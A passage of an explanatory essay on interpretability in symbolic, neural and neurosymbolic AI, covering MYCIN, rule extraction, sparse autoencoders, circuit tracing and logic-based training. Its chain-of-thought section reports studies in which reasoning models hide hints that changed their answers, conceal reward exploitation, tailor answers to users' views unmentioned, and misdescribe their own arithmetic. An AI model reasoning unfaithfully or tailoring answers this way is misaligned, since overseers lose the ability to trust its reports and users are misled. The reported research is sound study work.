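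One MYCIN rule was not to prescribe tetracycline to a patient under eight years old. The reason is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule includes neither effect. For a seven-year-old, MYCIN could produce a trace that was correct at every step and still left the physician with no idea what the drug would do to the child. The reason matters in unusual cases. If tetracycline were the only drug likely to save the child's life, a physician would probably accept stained teeth, but could not make that judgment from the trace alone.

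Clancey thinks that if a rule identifies a bacterium by its properties or follows from a definition, it is enough to point that out, but that rules about causes need a medical argument. One such rule gives E. coli as a possible cause, with a certainty factor of 0.4, when a patient with bacterial meningitis is taking steroids and there is only circumstantial evidence of the organism. The argument for it is that steroids weaken the immune system, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection. The 0.4 is hard to interpret, and harder to break down than the rule's wording, because certainty factors in such rules mix how likely a diagnosis is with how important it is not to overlook it.

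MYCIN also could not explain the order of its questions. It might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because someone had entered the alcoholism rule first. In other places, a rule's author had put one condition before another for medical reasons, but the program had no record of those reasons.

Adding the reasons behind the rules is difficult, because Clancey found that physicians often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct, or did so slowly and tentatively. In the 1970s he and his colleagues thought of such reasons as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, instead describes them as accounts written after the fact, which help people understand why someone wrote a rule and improve it, but don't prove it right. A trace is therefore most useful to someone who already knows the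 subject well enough to judge the rules in it.

### Readable parts and unreadable wholes

The E. coli trace supports the claim by d'Avila Garcez and Lamb that rules can explain single cases even when there are too many rules to understand as a whole. But one of their own examples, the random forest, suggests that the claim needs qualifying. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, often hundreds, that vote on the answer. Each tree is trained on a different random sample of the data. Any one tree is a set of readable rules, yet people generally find forests opaque. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb mention them as a reminder that neural networks are not the only models that need explaining.

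A forest of decision trees also has a complete record of the conditions tested in each case. If 500 trees each test ten conditions, that record contains 5,000 conditions. It would be accurate, but no loan applicant would learn anything useful from it.

Lipton notes that a model's size can be very different from the amount of computation it does for one case, which explains why MYCIN's traces are more useful than a forest's. A balanced decision tree with 20 levels of questions has about a million end points, but each case passes through only 20 questions. MYCIN's conclusion about E. coli used three rules, and would have used the same three if the program had contained 600. In a forest, every tree votes on every case. So a symbolic system can explain single cases well only if a few rules decide each one, which depends on the system's design and not just on its being symbolic.

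### Whether readable models are less accurate

The other half of premise 4 is that symbolic systems are too weak alone. Many researchers believe there is a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), an influential survey by Alejandro Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, draws this trade-off as a curve, with rule-based and linear models at the interpretable end and deep learning at the accurate end. The curve is tentative and does not plot measurements. Even according to the survey, complex models are not necessarily more accurate when the data are well structured and the inputs are informative.

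Rudin calls the idea of a necessary trade-off a myth. She criticises a similar drawing by DARPA, the US military's research agency, because it is not based on data and its axes have no units. Her claim is about structured data with meaningful inputs, such as age and number of offences. She reports that the three-rule list above is as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use and that needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one mistake in a form with 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

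Readability can even improve accuracy, as Rudin found when predicting failures in New York's electricity grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. But interpreting the results let the team correct the data and discard false assumptions, which improved accuracy significantly.

Several newer comparisons support her. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer et al., 2024) tested seven generalized additive models against seven commonly used models on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results, so a person can see how much age, for example, contributes at 30 or 60. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab et al., 2026) used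 ten models to identify people who had had a heart attack among 442,067 respondents to an American health survey. An explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model that also includes some pairs of inputs, ranked a random person who had had a heart attack above a random person who hadn't 84.3% of the time, compared with 84.4% for the best opaque model.

Their EBM was as accurate as an opaque model, but with a single threshold for everyone it missed a larger share of heart attacks in women than in men, by about 13 percentage points. The researchers could see in the model how sex interacted with age, general health and smoking. They cut the gap to about one point by editing the curves and adjusting the baseline for each sex. Separate thresholds for men and women did almost exactly the same for the opaque model, so the EBM's advantage here was that it made the cause of the gap easier to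 see.

On larger benchmarks, less interpretable models do better. *TabArena* (2025) compared models on 51 carefully chosen datasets using Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. The best version of the EBM was rated 1292 and the top neural network 1569, so the network should win about 83% of the time. Linear models reached only 919. Elo ratings don't measure the margin of each win, but *TabArena* measured that too. On average, the best method for each dataset had 14% less error than the EBM and 31% less than the best linear model.

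The opaque models have improved since then. *Thinking in Depth* (2026) ranks 37 methods on the same 51 datasets, and that network comes ninth. The eight methods above it are all tabular foundation models, which are networks trained in advance on many other tables. Linear models are still near the bottom.

These results are compatible, because the performance gap between readable and opaque models varies a great deal between datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) reports scores out of 1 on seven of them. On one, a decision tree scored 0.787 and the best opaque model 0.815. On another, the scores were 0.448 and 0.638. So for data in tables, Rudin is right that the trade-off isn't necessary and can be negligible, while the curve roughly describes the average. A bank can train both kinds of model on its own records and compare them without settling the general question.

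Much of the evidence for accurate readable models is not about symbolic AI. The EBM, for example, is a statistical model and contains no rules of inference. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) sort 16 interpretable methods by Lipton's senses and class the EBM as decomposable but not simulatable. Each of its curves has a meaning, but the heart attack model had 37 inputs, which is too many curves for a person to add up in their head. Decision trees and rule lists are closer to symbolic AI. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 pharmaceutical tasks in which they were slightly less accurate than opaque combinations of models. Billa and colleagues also found that methods designed to produce very compact models took significantly longer to train, which supports London's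 reply to Rudin.

### Images, language and the cost of writing rules

The gap is much larger with images. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning brought major gains there, but she thinks designers can build some interpretability into vision networks without losing accuracy. A rule needs meaningful conditions, and a photograph supplies only the brightness of each pixel. Shifting a handwritten 7 slightly to the left changes many pixel values, but it is still a 7. People recognise it without knowing how, so they can't write the rule down.

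*Interpretability in ML*, a forum post, describes a decision tree trained on the 784 pixel values of images of handwritten digits. The tree was right 50% of the time. It had only three levels, too few to give a separate answer for each of the ten digits. Even this small tree was hard to interpret, because nobody could tell why those particular pixels mattered. A tree that used features such as the number of corners made more sense but was much less accurate. A symbolic model is therefore not readable if its inputs mean nothing to people. MYCIN avoided this problem because a person looked through the microscope and typed in a description such as "rod".

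Language poses a different difficulty because understanding a sentence can depend on almost any fact about the world. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave the example of the sentence "The box was in the pen" in a story about a child who finds his toy box. A reader knows that this pen is a playpen because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. No grammar contains that fact, so a program that handled language by explicit rules would need it written down, along with an enormous number of others.

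Lenat's answer was to write these facts down, and Cyc is the best evidence of how much work that takes. In 1986 he estimated that the job would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By the time he died in 2023, Cyc contained tens of millions of statements and, by common estimates, had taken around 2,000 person-years. He had hoped that Cyc would eventually contain enough knowledge to learn by reading, so that people could stop entering facts by hand, but it never reached that point. Meanwhile, language models learned to handle sentences like Bar-Hillel's from ordinary text, without anyone entering facts such as the sizes of pens.

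d'Avila Garcez and Lamb accept that hand-built expert systems will not lead to AI, but they object to equating symbolic AI with rules that people write. Symbolic programs can learn rules too. From a few facts about who is whose mother or father, such a program can learn a definition of "ancestor" that works for a family tree of any length. This removes much of the cost of writing rules, but it doesn't help with perception, because the program still needs its facts in symbols and can't get them from a family photograph. Writing rules by hand remains practical where the subject is narrow and people have already agreed on the rules, as with the welding standards in the Penn State project. Even there, the students are training a neural network to look at the welds.

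## Explaining a trained neural network

Premise 3, that neural networks alone are not interpretable, is true of the raw connection strengths, but researchers have worked for decades on explaining networks after training. Some extract rules from the network, some trace the computation inside it, and some rely on the reasoning a language model writes out before it answers.

### Why a network is hard to read

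*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, reports that as early as 1986, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues discussed distributed representations, which spread a concept over many units. Some single units, however, have a clear meaning. In 2015 and 2016, researchers who inspected language networks by hand found units that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. If every unit had such a clear meaning, a person could label them one at a time.

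But a typical unit responds to several unrelated things. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, give part of the likely reason, which is that a network represents more concepts than it has units. Researchers call this superposition, and it is possible even with two units and three concepts. Suppose a network that sorts letters to a bank has to record whether a letter concerns a mortgage, a stolen card or a death:

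| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage | 1 | 0 |
| Stolen card | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Death | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a stolen card, a later unit multiplies the two values by −0.5 and 0.87 and adds the results. The sum is about 1 if the letter is about a stolen card and −0.5 if it is about one of the other two topics. The same method works for the other two concepts. Neither unit stands for anything by itself, since a value of −0.5 in unit 1 could mean a stolen card or a death. The arrangement fails if a letter is about all three topics, because the values then cancel to zero, just as they would be if it were about none of them. It therefore suits concepts that rarely occur together, and a language model represents a great many such concepts.

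### Extracting rules from a network

The oldest way around this problem is to ignore the units and describe what the network does in rules. TREPAN, an algorithm that Mark Craven and colleagues developed in the 1990s, does this by growing a decision tree. *X-TREPAN* (2015) describes its central idea, which is to use the network as an "oracle" that can classify any example the algorithm needs. For the bank's lending network, it would work roughly as follows:

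1. TREPAN runs the network on past applicants and records its verdicts. It ignores whether these people repaid their loans, because the tree should copy the network, including its mistakes.
2. The tree starts with one answer for everybody. If the network accepts 70% of applicants, the answer "accept" matches it 70% of the time.
3. TREPAN looks for the question that best separates the people the network accepts from those it rejects. Suppose this is whether the loan runs for more than 12 months. Short loans make up 60% of applications, and the network accepts 95% of them. It rejects 67.5% of the long loans. A tree that accepts all short loans and rejects all long ones matches the network in 57% + 27% = 84% of cases.
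4. TREPAN extends the branch that promises the largest improvement. Perfecting the branch for short loans would add only 3 percentage points, while perfecting the one for long loans would add 13, so it works on long loans first.
5. As the branches divide, each has fewer past applicants left to learn from. TREPAN then makes up new ones who fit the branch, such as people with low savings who want a long loan, and obtains the network's verdict on them.
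6. It repeats this until the tree reaches a size limit or no branch needs extending.

*A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) lists several later algorithms that build on TREPAN. The usual measure of their success is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the rules and the network give the same answer. Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 applicants correctly, and rules with 95% fidelity disagree with it on 50. If there are only two possible answers, one of them must be right in each disagreement. The rules' accuracy can therefore be anywhere from 85%, if the network is right in all 50 cases, to 95%, if it is wrong in all 50. In those 50 cases, the rules describe a different decision from the one the network made.

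Where the disagreements fall also matters. If all 50 are among the network's 100 mistakes, the rules reproduce only half of those mistakes. The rules would be more accurate than the network, but an auditor would learn nothing from them about why the network made the other 50. For this reason, the experiments in *NN2Rules* (2022), which presents another extraction method, separately measure fidelity on the network's mistakes.

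Even perfect fidelity on past applicants doesn't prove that the rules give the network's actual reason. The network might reject people because of the district they live in, while the rules reject the same people because of their low savings. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb point out that many companies have removed gender and race from their systems as a precaution, although other inputs can stand in for them. They hope extraction will expose such hidden bias. TREPAN's made-up applicants help because they can include people with high savings from the suspect district, who may be missing from the past data.

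Higher fidelity usually requires more rules, which makes the explanation harder to understand. Suppose a network scores income and savings from 0 to 1 and accepts anyone whose scores add up to more than 1. The boundary between acceptance and rejection is a diagonal line on a graph of the two scores. A tree that tests one input at a time can only approximate this line with a staircase. If applicants are spread evenly over the graph and the staircase has k equal steps, the tree and the network make different decisions for 1/(4k) of them. So 5 steps give a fidelity of 95%, 25 steps give 99%, and 250 steps give 99.9%. Few people reading a list of 250 rules would recognise that the network just adds the two scores and checks whether the total is more than 1.

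One remedy is to train the network so that it is easier to copy. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) reports experiments that penalized connection strengths during training. In most cases, the trees extracted from these networks had higher fidelity and shorter paths than trees from ordinary networks. With L1-orthogonal regularization, all but one of the fidelity scores were at least 0.90. This approach needs no symbols inside the network, but it requires the bank to plan for explanation before training.

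d'Avila Garcez and Lamb would ideally like an extraction method with a proof that its rules are correct, but they note that the cost of such methods normally grows exponentially. A simple way to see the difficulty is to imagine checking every case. With 33 yes-or-no inputs there are 2³³, or about 8.6 billion, possible applicants, and each further input doubles the number. With 100 inputs, no computer could check them all.

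Checking a random sample takes far less work but gives a weaker guarantee. If a tree and a network disagreed about 1% of applicants, the chance of finding no disagreement among 300 random ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) applies this kind of reasoning to the algorithm TREPAC, which estimates how many examples and branches it needs for a tree that is probably close to the network. The test case was gender bias in language models. Such a guarantee holds only for inputs from the same population as the sample.

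If the rules almost always agree with the network, the bank may not need the network. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb accept that one could then call it superfluous. The bank could decide by the rules instead, and rule A would then be the actual reason for rejecting the homeowner.

Many popular tools explain only part of a network's behavior. LIME, one of the best known, explains a single answer. It makes many variations of the input, records the network's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum that approximates the network near the original input. The parts of the input with the largest weights become the explanation. In a loan decision, for example, a weighted sum treats the effect of savings as constant, so it may fit badly if that effect depends on the length of the loan.

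d'Avila Garcez and Lamb complain that many newer methods of explanation have abandoned fidelity as a measure of quality, which makes it easier for an explanation to look excellent and be wrong. They say that LIME's explanations can have very low fidelity, and that the same is true of tools that consultancy firms use. They don't object to explaining one answer at a time, but they want developers to measure how well every such explanation matches the network.

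Rule extraction works best for networks like the bank's, whose inputs already have names, and much less well for networks that start from pixels. Extracting rules separately from each layer of a deep network doesn't easily solve this problem. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb describe this approach and warn that the loss of accuracy may compound. If the rules for each layer were right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, the rules for five layers would all be right only about 77% of the time.

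### Tracing the computation inside a network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what the parts of a network do and how they produce its output. Barez and colleagues see a precedent in 1990s work on small networks, which extracted finite automata, machines that move between a fixed set of states by explicit rules. Today's language models are vastly larger, and the first difficulty is undoing superposition.

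The most popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder. Let h be the list of values in one layer of the network when it processes a word. An encoder turns h into a list of features, z, which is usually much longer. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original values as ĥ = b + Dz, where each column of D is the pattern that belongs to one feature and b is a constant. Training looks for the encoder and decoder that minimise, on average,

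‖h − ĥ‖² + λΩ(z)

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding h, the second penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. In the example of the bank's letters, the values (−0.5, −0.87) could come from the "death" feature alone at strength 1, or from "death" at strength 1.5 with the other two features at 0.5. The second term favours using "death" alone. Researchers then name a feature by looking at texts in which it is active.

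Finding a feature with a sensible name doesn't prove that the network uses it. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and found that researchers need different evidence for a feature's meaning, its usefulness and its role in the computation. In one experiment, researchers applied autoencoders to untrained networks with random weights. In several settings, the features scored about as well on standard interpretability measures as those from trained networks. In another experiment, on artificial data with 128 known features, a common type of autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them when it could use 20 at a time, but only 23.4% when it could use 50. Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model to compare with.

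Changing a feature and watching the output is better evidence, but it can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues, in which an edit changed the model's answer as expected, but only by sending a signal along a route the model had not been using, so the explanation behind the edit was wrong. Features can also be less useful than simpler tools. In a test of making a model answer in a chosen language, a method that adjusted the network's values directly scored 84.5, while a similar method that used autoencoder features scored 42.3. Differences in how the researchers set up the two methods may explain part of the gap.

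To explain an answer, researchers also need to know how features affect one another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, start by training a large set of features to reproduce the output of the network's ordinary units, and then put the features in place of those units. For one prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one:

contribution of feature s to feature t = aₛ × wₛₜ

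Here aₛ is how active feature s is, and wₛₜ is the strength of the connection. The result is a graph that can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. A program then removes the less important parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and other nodes, and the smaller graph explains 20% less of the behaviour. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain, so researchers group related features by hand. Finally, they change features in the original network to see whether it responds as the graph predicts.

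Lindsey and colleagues used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. The model correctly completed the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also showed a more direct path from the Dallas features to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A person can follow this chain much as they could MYCIN's rules, although nobody wrote the steps.

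But Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them "satisfying insight" into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then they had found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The method doesn't explain attention, the part of the network that determines which earlier words to draw on. In a smaller model, Ameisen and colleagues found that the version with substituted features predicted the same next token (a word or part of a word) as the original for 50% of a set of prompts that excluded easy ones. This fidelity is far below that of the best extracted trees, although a next token is much harder to match than a yes-or-no verdict. When analyzing a single prompt, the researchers add corrections that make the outputs agree exactly. Nobody can interpret these corrections, so the agreement is not evidence that the graph is right.

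These figures are from March 2025, and the field has developed since. Barez and colleagues (November 2026) cover newer ideas such as training networks with few active connections and training language models to describe internal activity in words. They still see a gap between what models can do and how well people understand how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. They also think it is unclear whether current methods can deal with the most serious failures, such as a model that deceives its developers. AI may speed up interpretability research. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan (2025) reports that AI agents can already run experiments, and that the bottleneck is now reviewing their work and deciding whether to trust it.

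This evidence shows that premise 3 is too strong, because researchers can now explain some of what a large network does without adding symbols to it. But they can't yet explain every answer a user might ask about, as a hospital or a rejected applicant would need them to.

### Reading a model's own reasoning

Reasoning models seem easier to explain. These language models are trained to write out their steps, often at length, before they answer. Their reasoning is in ordinary language, so anyone can read it, but it explains the answer only if it is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the output.

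In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this with multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes their method and extends it to more models. A model answers each question twice, once normally and once with a hint that favours a particular answer, such as that a professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1's did in 39%. In a further test, Chen and colleagues found that when training led models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

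Later measurements vary widely. Young tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 questions and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The share of these cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the test for an acknowledgement was broader. The average over all 12 models also depended on the method of judging, and was 69.7% by one method and 82.6% by another. Figures such as 25% or 75% are therefore not fixed properties of a model.

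The share of hints acknowledged in the reasoning also depended on the kind of hint. It was 79.4% for hints that offered an answer from a stolen key, but only 35.5% for those stating that the model had chosen the same answer before. A rougher keyword count found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers.

In ordinary use, the influences on a model's answer may be harder to spot than a planted hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models about matters such as a county's vote on resettling refugees, and included information about the user's own views. Either a summary stated these views directly, or the model had to infer them from emails or browsing history. The information arrived in the user's message or through a tool, as it might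 when an AI agent searches a mailbox. For answers that matched the user's views, the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models mentioned this less often when the views were implicit and when they came through a tool. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap between messages and tools.

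Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted information. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports it on standard tests. For instance, a model may give the same answer to two contradictory questions and justify it differently each time. Reasoning models were more faithful than ordinary language models, but not entirely so.

Studies of a network's interior can show what its written account leaves out. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using a kind of lookup table, which gave the rough result of adding a number near 36 to one near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding digits and carrying the one. When given a hint that the answer to a trigonometry problem was 4, it wrote what looked like a calculation leading to 4, but the internal evidence showed that it had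 worked backwards from the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin, cited in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), trained simple classifiers on a model's internal values to predict whether it would use a hint. Before the model had written any reasoning, the classifiers predicted this as accurately as another language model did after reading the full text.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, conclude that people should not treat a model's written reasoning as an explanation without further checks. For the reasoning to be faithful, they say, each step must make a difference to the answer, the answer must depend on the reasoning, no important cause may be missing, and the steps must follow properly from one another. They estimate that 217 of 1,000 recent papers on written reasoning relied on it to show how a model works, including 14 of the 35 on medical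 AI.

Their last condition seems too strict, as they partly concede, because a model's text may accurately describe bad reasoning. They also acknowledge Zaman and Srivastava's objection that tests with hints can overstate unfaithfulness, because a text that omits a hint may still report other steps the answer depended on. Young describes experiments by Lanham and colleagues, who shortened models' reasoning or inserted mistakes into it and found that the effect on the answer varied a great deal between tasks. Written reasoning can therefore be useful for spotting problems, since a reader learns something important from a text that mentions a hint. But a text that contains nothing suspicious is weak evidence that nothing suspicious happened.

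### Symbols that a network learns by itself

Some networks seem to develop something like symbols without anyone adding them. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama3-70B, a language model from Meta, completes simple patterns. For example, after "cup, lamp, cup", "tree, road, tree" and "fish, door", the next word should be "fish", because each group follows the pattern ABA. The model was right 95% of the time with randomly chosen tokens, so it can't have been relying on familiar word combinations.

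Yang and colleagues found three stages, each of which depends on a different set of attention heads, the components that move information between words:

1. In early layers, some heads compare the words in each group and mark the final "cup" and the final "tree" as having the role A, whatever the words are.
2. In middle layers, other heads see that both complete groups end in A and predict that the next word will have the role A too.
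3. In late layers, a third set of heads looks up which word has the role A in the unfinished group, and the model produces "fish".

A computer program does much the same when it stores a value under a variable name and retrieves it later. To test this account, the researchers ran the model on a second prompt in which the same words ended each group but played the role B, as in "lamp, cup, cup". They then copied the output of the early heads from this run into the original one. The model's answer shifted from "fish" towards "door", as expected if these heads carry the role and not the word. When the researchers disabled the most important heads of any of the three types, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Disabling less important heads in the same layers had a similar effect only when they disabled almost all of them.

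The match with symbols is only approximate, because the outputs of the early and middle heads still contained some information about the particular words, which a true variable would not. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may explain why a language model's reasoning can depend on the subject matter as well as on logical form. They also studied only one very simple task in one model, and they started with a hypothesis about what they would find.

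Yang and colleagues conclude from this result that developers don't need to add symbols. Some researchers had argued that a network could reason abstractly only if it had built-in machinery for symbols, and Llama3-70B has none. But Yang and colleagues also think the result vindicates the older claim that abstract reasoning requires symbol processing of some kind, whether learned or built in.

Both points are about what a network can do, not whether people can understand it. But a supporter of convergence could use the same result to argue that symbols make a network readable. The researchers could explain this behaviour in three steps because people already understand roles and variables. The same could be said of the Texas features and the bank's extracted rules. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb similarly write that, even if all the reasoning happens inside a network, a symbolic description of it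 is still desirable for explanation and trust.

This is a good argument for describing networks in symbols, but it doesn't show that the symbols should be part of the system. A description that researchers write afterwards doesn't help produce the answer, so it doesn't make the network any more neurosymbolic. The better reason to build symbols in is that an outside description can be wrong about the network and takes a great deal of work to check. If a system has to apply a rule to reach its answer, the rule is at least part of the true explanation.

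## Ways of joining neural networks and symbols

Some combined systems use rules only during training. Others apply them to every case, but only after a neural network has turned an image or text into symbols. Premise 5, that a combination keeps the interpretability of the symbolic part and the performance of the neural part, can therefore hold for some designs but not others.

### Kautz's six patterns

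Henry Kautz's scheme sorts systems by how their parts connect. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb and Wang, Yang and Wu (2022), in *Towards Data-and Knowledge-Driven AI*, describe the six patterns roughly as follows:

- **Symbols in, symbols out.** An ordinary network takes in words and produces words, as in machine translation.
- **A symbolic program that calls a network.** AlphaGo's search through possible moves uses a network to evaluate positions.
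- **A network that passes its output to a symbolic program.** The network identifies the objects in a picture, for example, and the program uses them to answer a question.
- **Rules compiled into a network.** Developers put symbolic knowledge into the training examples, or into the network's structure and initial connection strengths.
- **Rules in the training loss.** The loss is the number that training tries to reduce, and here it grows when the network's output breaks a rule.
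- **A symbolic reasoner inside a network.** Kautz thinks this pattern has the most potential, but Wang and colleagues know of no system that truly meets his standard for it.

The borders between the patterns are not sharp. Both of these surveys treat DeepProbLog, a programming language described below, as a network that passes its output to a symbolic program, but *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, by Mättas, Järv and Tammet, lists it among solvers that call a network, which is AlphaGo's pattern. For someone who wants to understand an answer, the pattern matters less than whether the system still uses the rules when it produces that answer.

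### Rules in the training loss

In ordinary logic a rule is either satisfied or broken, so most of the small steps by which a network learns make no difference to it. Logic Tensor Networks (LTNs) get around this by giving every statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. If a and b are the degrees of truth of A and B, Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, recommend these definitions:

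- not A = 1 − a
- A and B = ab
- A or B = a + b − ab
- A implies B = 1 − a + ab

Neural networks supply the degrees of truth. In *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026), for instance, one network assigns a degree of truth to the statement that a given loan application is approved.

Suppose a weld inspection network gives a weld 0.9 for "porous" and 0.2 for "defective", and the developers' rule is that porous implies defective. The rule's truth value is 1 − 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, and training adjusts the network to increase this value. Raising "defective" to 0.9 would bring it to 0.91, but lowering "porous" to 0.1 would bring it to 0.92. Training could therefore satisfy the rule equally well by making the network miss the pores.

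Labelled examples have to prevent this. In an LTN, a label is another statement that the network is trained to make true. If an inspector has labelled the weld as porous, lowering the truth value of "porous" satisfies the rule but violates the label. An inspector who is unsure can enter "porous or cracked", and training will use that too.

To score a rule over many welds, Badreddine and colleagues combine its degrees of truth t₁ to tₙ like this:

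truth for all welds = 1 − [((1 − t₁)ᵖ + … + (1 − tₙ)ᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

If the rule's truth is 0.28, 0.90 and 0.95 for three welds, setting p = 1 gives the average, 0.71. Setting p = 2 gives 0.58, because squaring the errors gives more weight to the largest one. As p rises, the score approaches the minimum, 0.28. Developers can choose p to decide how much a few exceptions should count.

After training, people can still read the rules and also query the network. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb explain that a user can enter any statement in the logic and see how far the trained network satisfies it. This gives an auditor an overall view, which a trace of one case cannot give.

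However, the scores can be misleading. Suppose 10 of 1,000 welds are porous, and the network detects the porosity in all ten but still passes them as sound. The average truth of "porous implies defective" is still 0.99, because the rule counts as true of every weld that isn't porous. Badreddine and colleagues let users restrict a statement to the cases that meet its condition, which here would give a score of 0. This requires the user to have definite information about which welds are porous.

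Degrees of truth also depart from ordinary logic. If "porous" has a truth of 0.9, then "porous and porous" has a truth of 0.81, although the two mean the same thing. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that logically equivalent rules can become different mathematical functions, so two wordings of the same rule may train a network differently.

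The main limitation for interpretability is that the finished model is still a network. If it calls a new weld defective, the rule helped set the connection strengths, but no step in the calculation applies it, and the network may be responding to a shadow. Giving the rule as the reason would be like the bank citing rule A for a decision its network made. However, Marconato and colleagues describe one way of using LTNs in which the network predicts the concepts and the system then picks the answer that best satisfies the rules. Here the rules help produce the answer, although it can still conflict with them.

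A related method, the semantic loss, uses the rules only during training. It calculates the probability that the network's predicted concepts fit both the rules and the correct answer, and penalises the network when this probability is low. Marconato and colleagues point out that the network may still break the rules unless training brings the penalty to exactly zero, and that even then it may break them on new inputs.

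Developers who need a guarantee can build the constraints into the network's output layer, so that it cannot produce a forbidden combination of answers, such as calling the same weld both porous and sound. This rules out one kind of mistake, but it doesn't make the answers easier to understand, because the constraint doesn't show why the network found the weld porous.

Mättas and colleagues classified the results of 152 papers. The largest share of the measured performance gains came from methods that use rules or other symbolic knowledge to shape a network's training. These methods often produce no trace for the user to read.

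### A network that feeds a logic program

DeepProbLog keeps its rules in use. It extends ProbLog, a language in which programmers attach probabilities to facts. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019) introduces ProbLog with the example of a burglar alarm. The chance of a burglary is 0.1, the chance of an earthquake is 0.2, and either one sets off the alarm. Mary has a 0.5 chance of hearing the alarm and calls if she hears it, so the chance that she calls is 0.5 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.14. Anyone can check each fact, each rule and the calculation.

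DeepProbLog differs only in that a neural network can supply some of the probabilities. Manhaeve and colleagues' main example is a program that adds two handwritten digits. For each image, a network gives a probability for every digit from 0 to 9. The program has a single rule: the sum of two images is Z if one shows the digit M, the other shows the digit N, and Z = M + N.

Suppose the network gives the left image a probability of 0.9 of being a 1 and 0.1 of being a 7. It gives the right image 0.8 for a 2 and 0.2 for a 3. The program multiplies the probabilities for each combination:

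| Left image | Right image | Sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| 7 | 2 | 9 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 |
| 7 | 3 | 10 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 |

The system answers 3 with a short trace: the left image is a 1, the right image is a 2, and 1 + 2 = 3. When several combinations give the same sum, the program adds their probabilities. In one of Manhaeve and colleagues' examples, the probability that two images add up to 1 is 0.8 × 0.6 for "0 and 1" plus 0.1 × 0.2 for "1 and 0", or 0.50. A user can see that almost all of this probability comes from "0 and 1".

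The network can learn to recognise digits even if nobody labels them and the training data contain only the sums. Suppose the left image is really a 7, so the correct sum is 9. Training then works backwards from the sum:

1. The program gives the correct sum a probability of only 0.08. The loss is the negative logarithm of this, about 2.5. It would be zero if the probability were 1.
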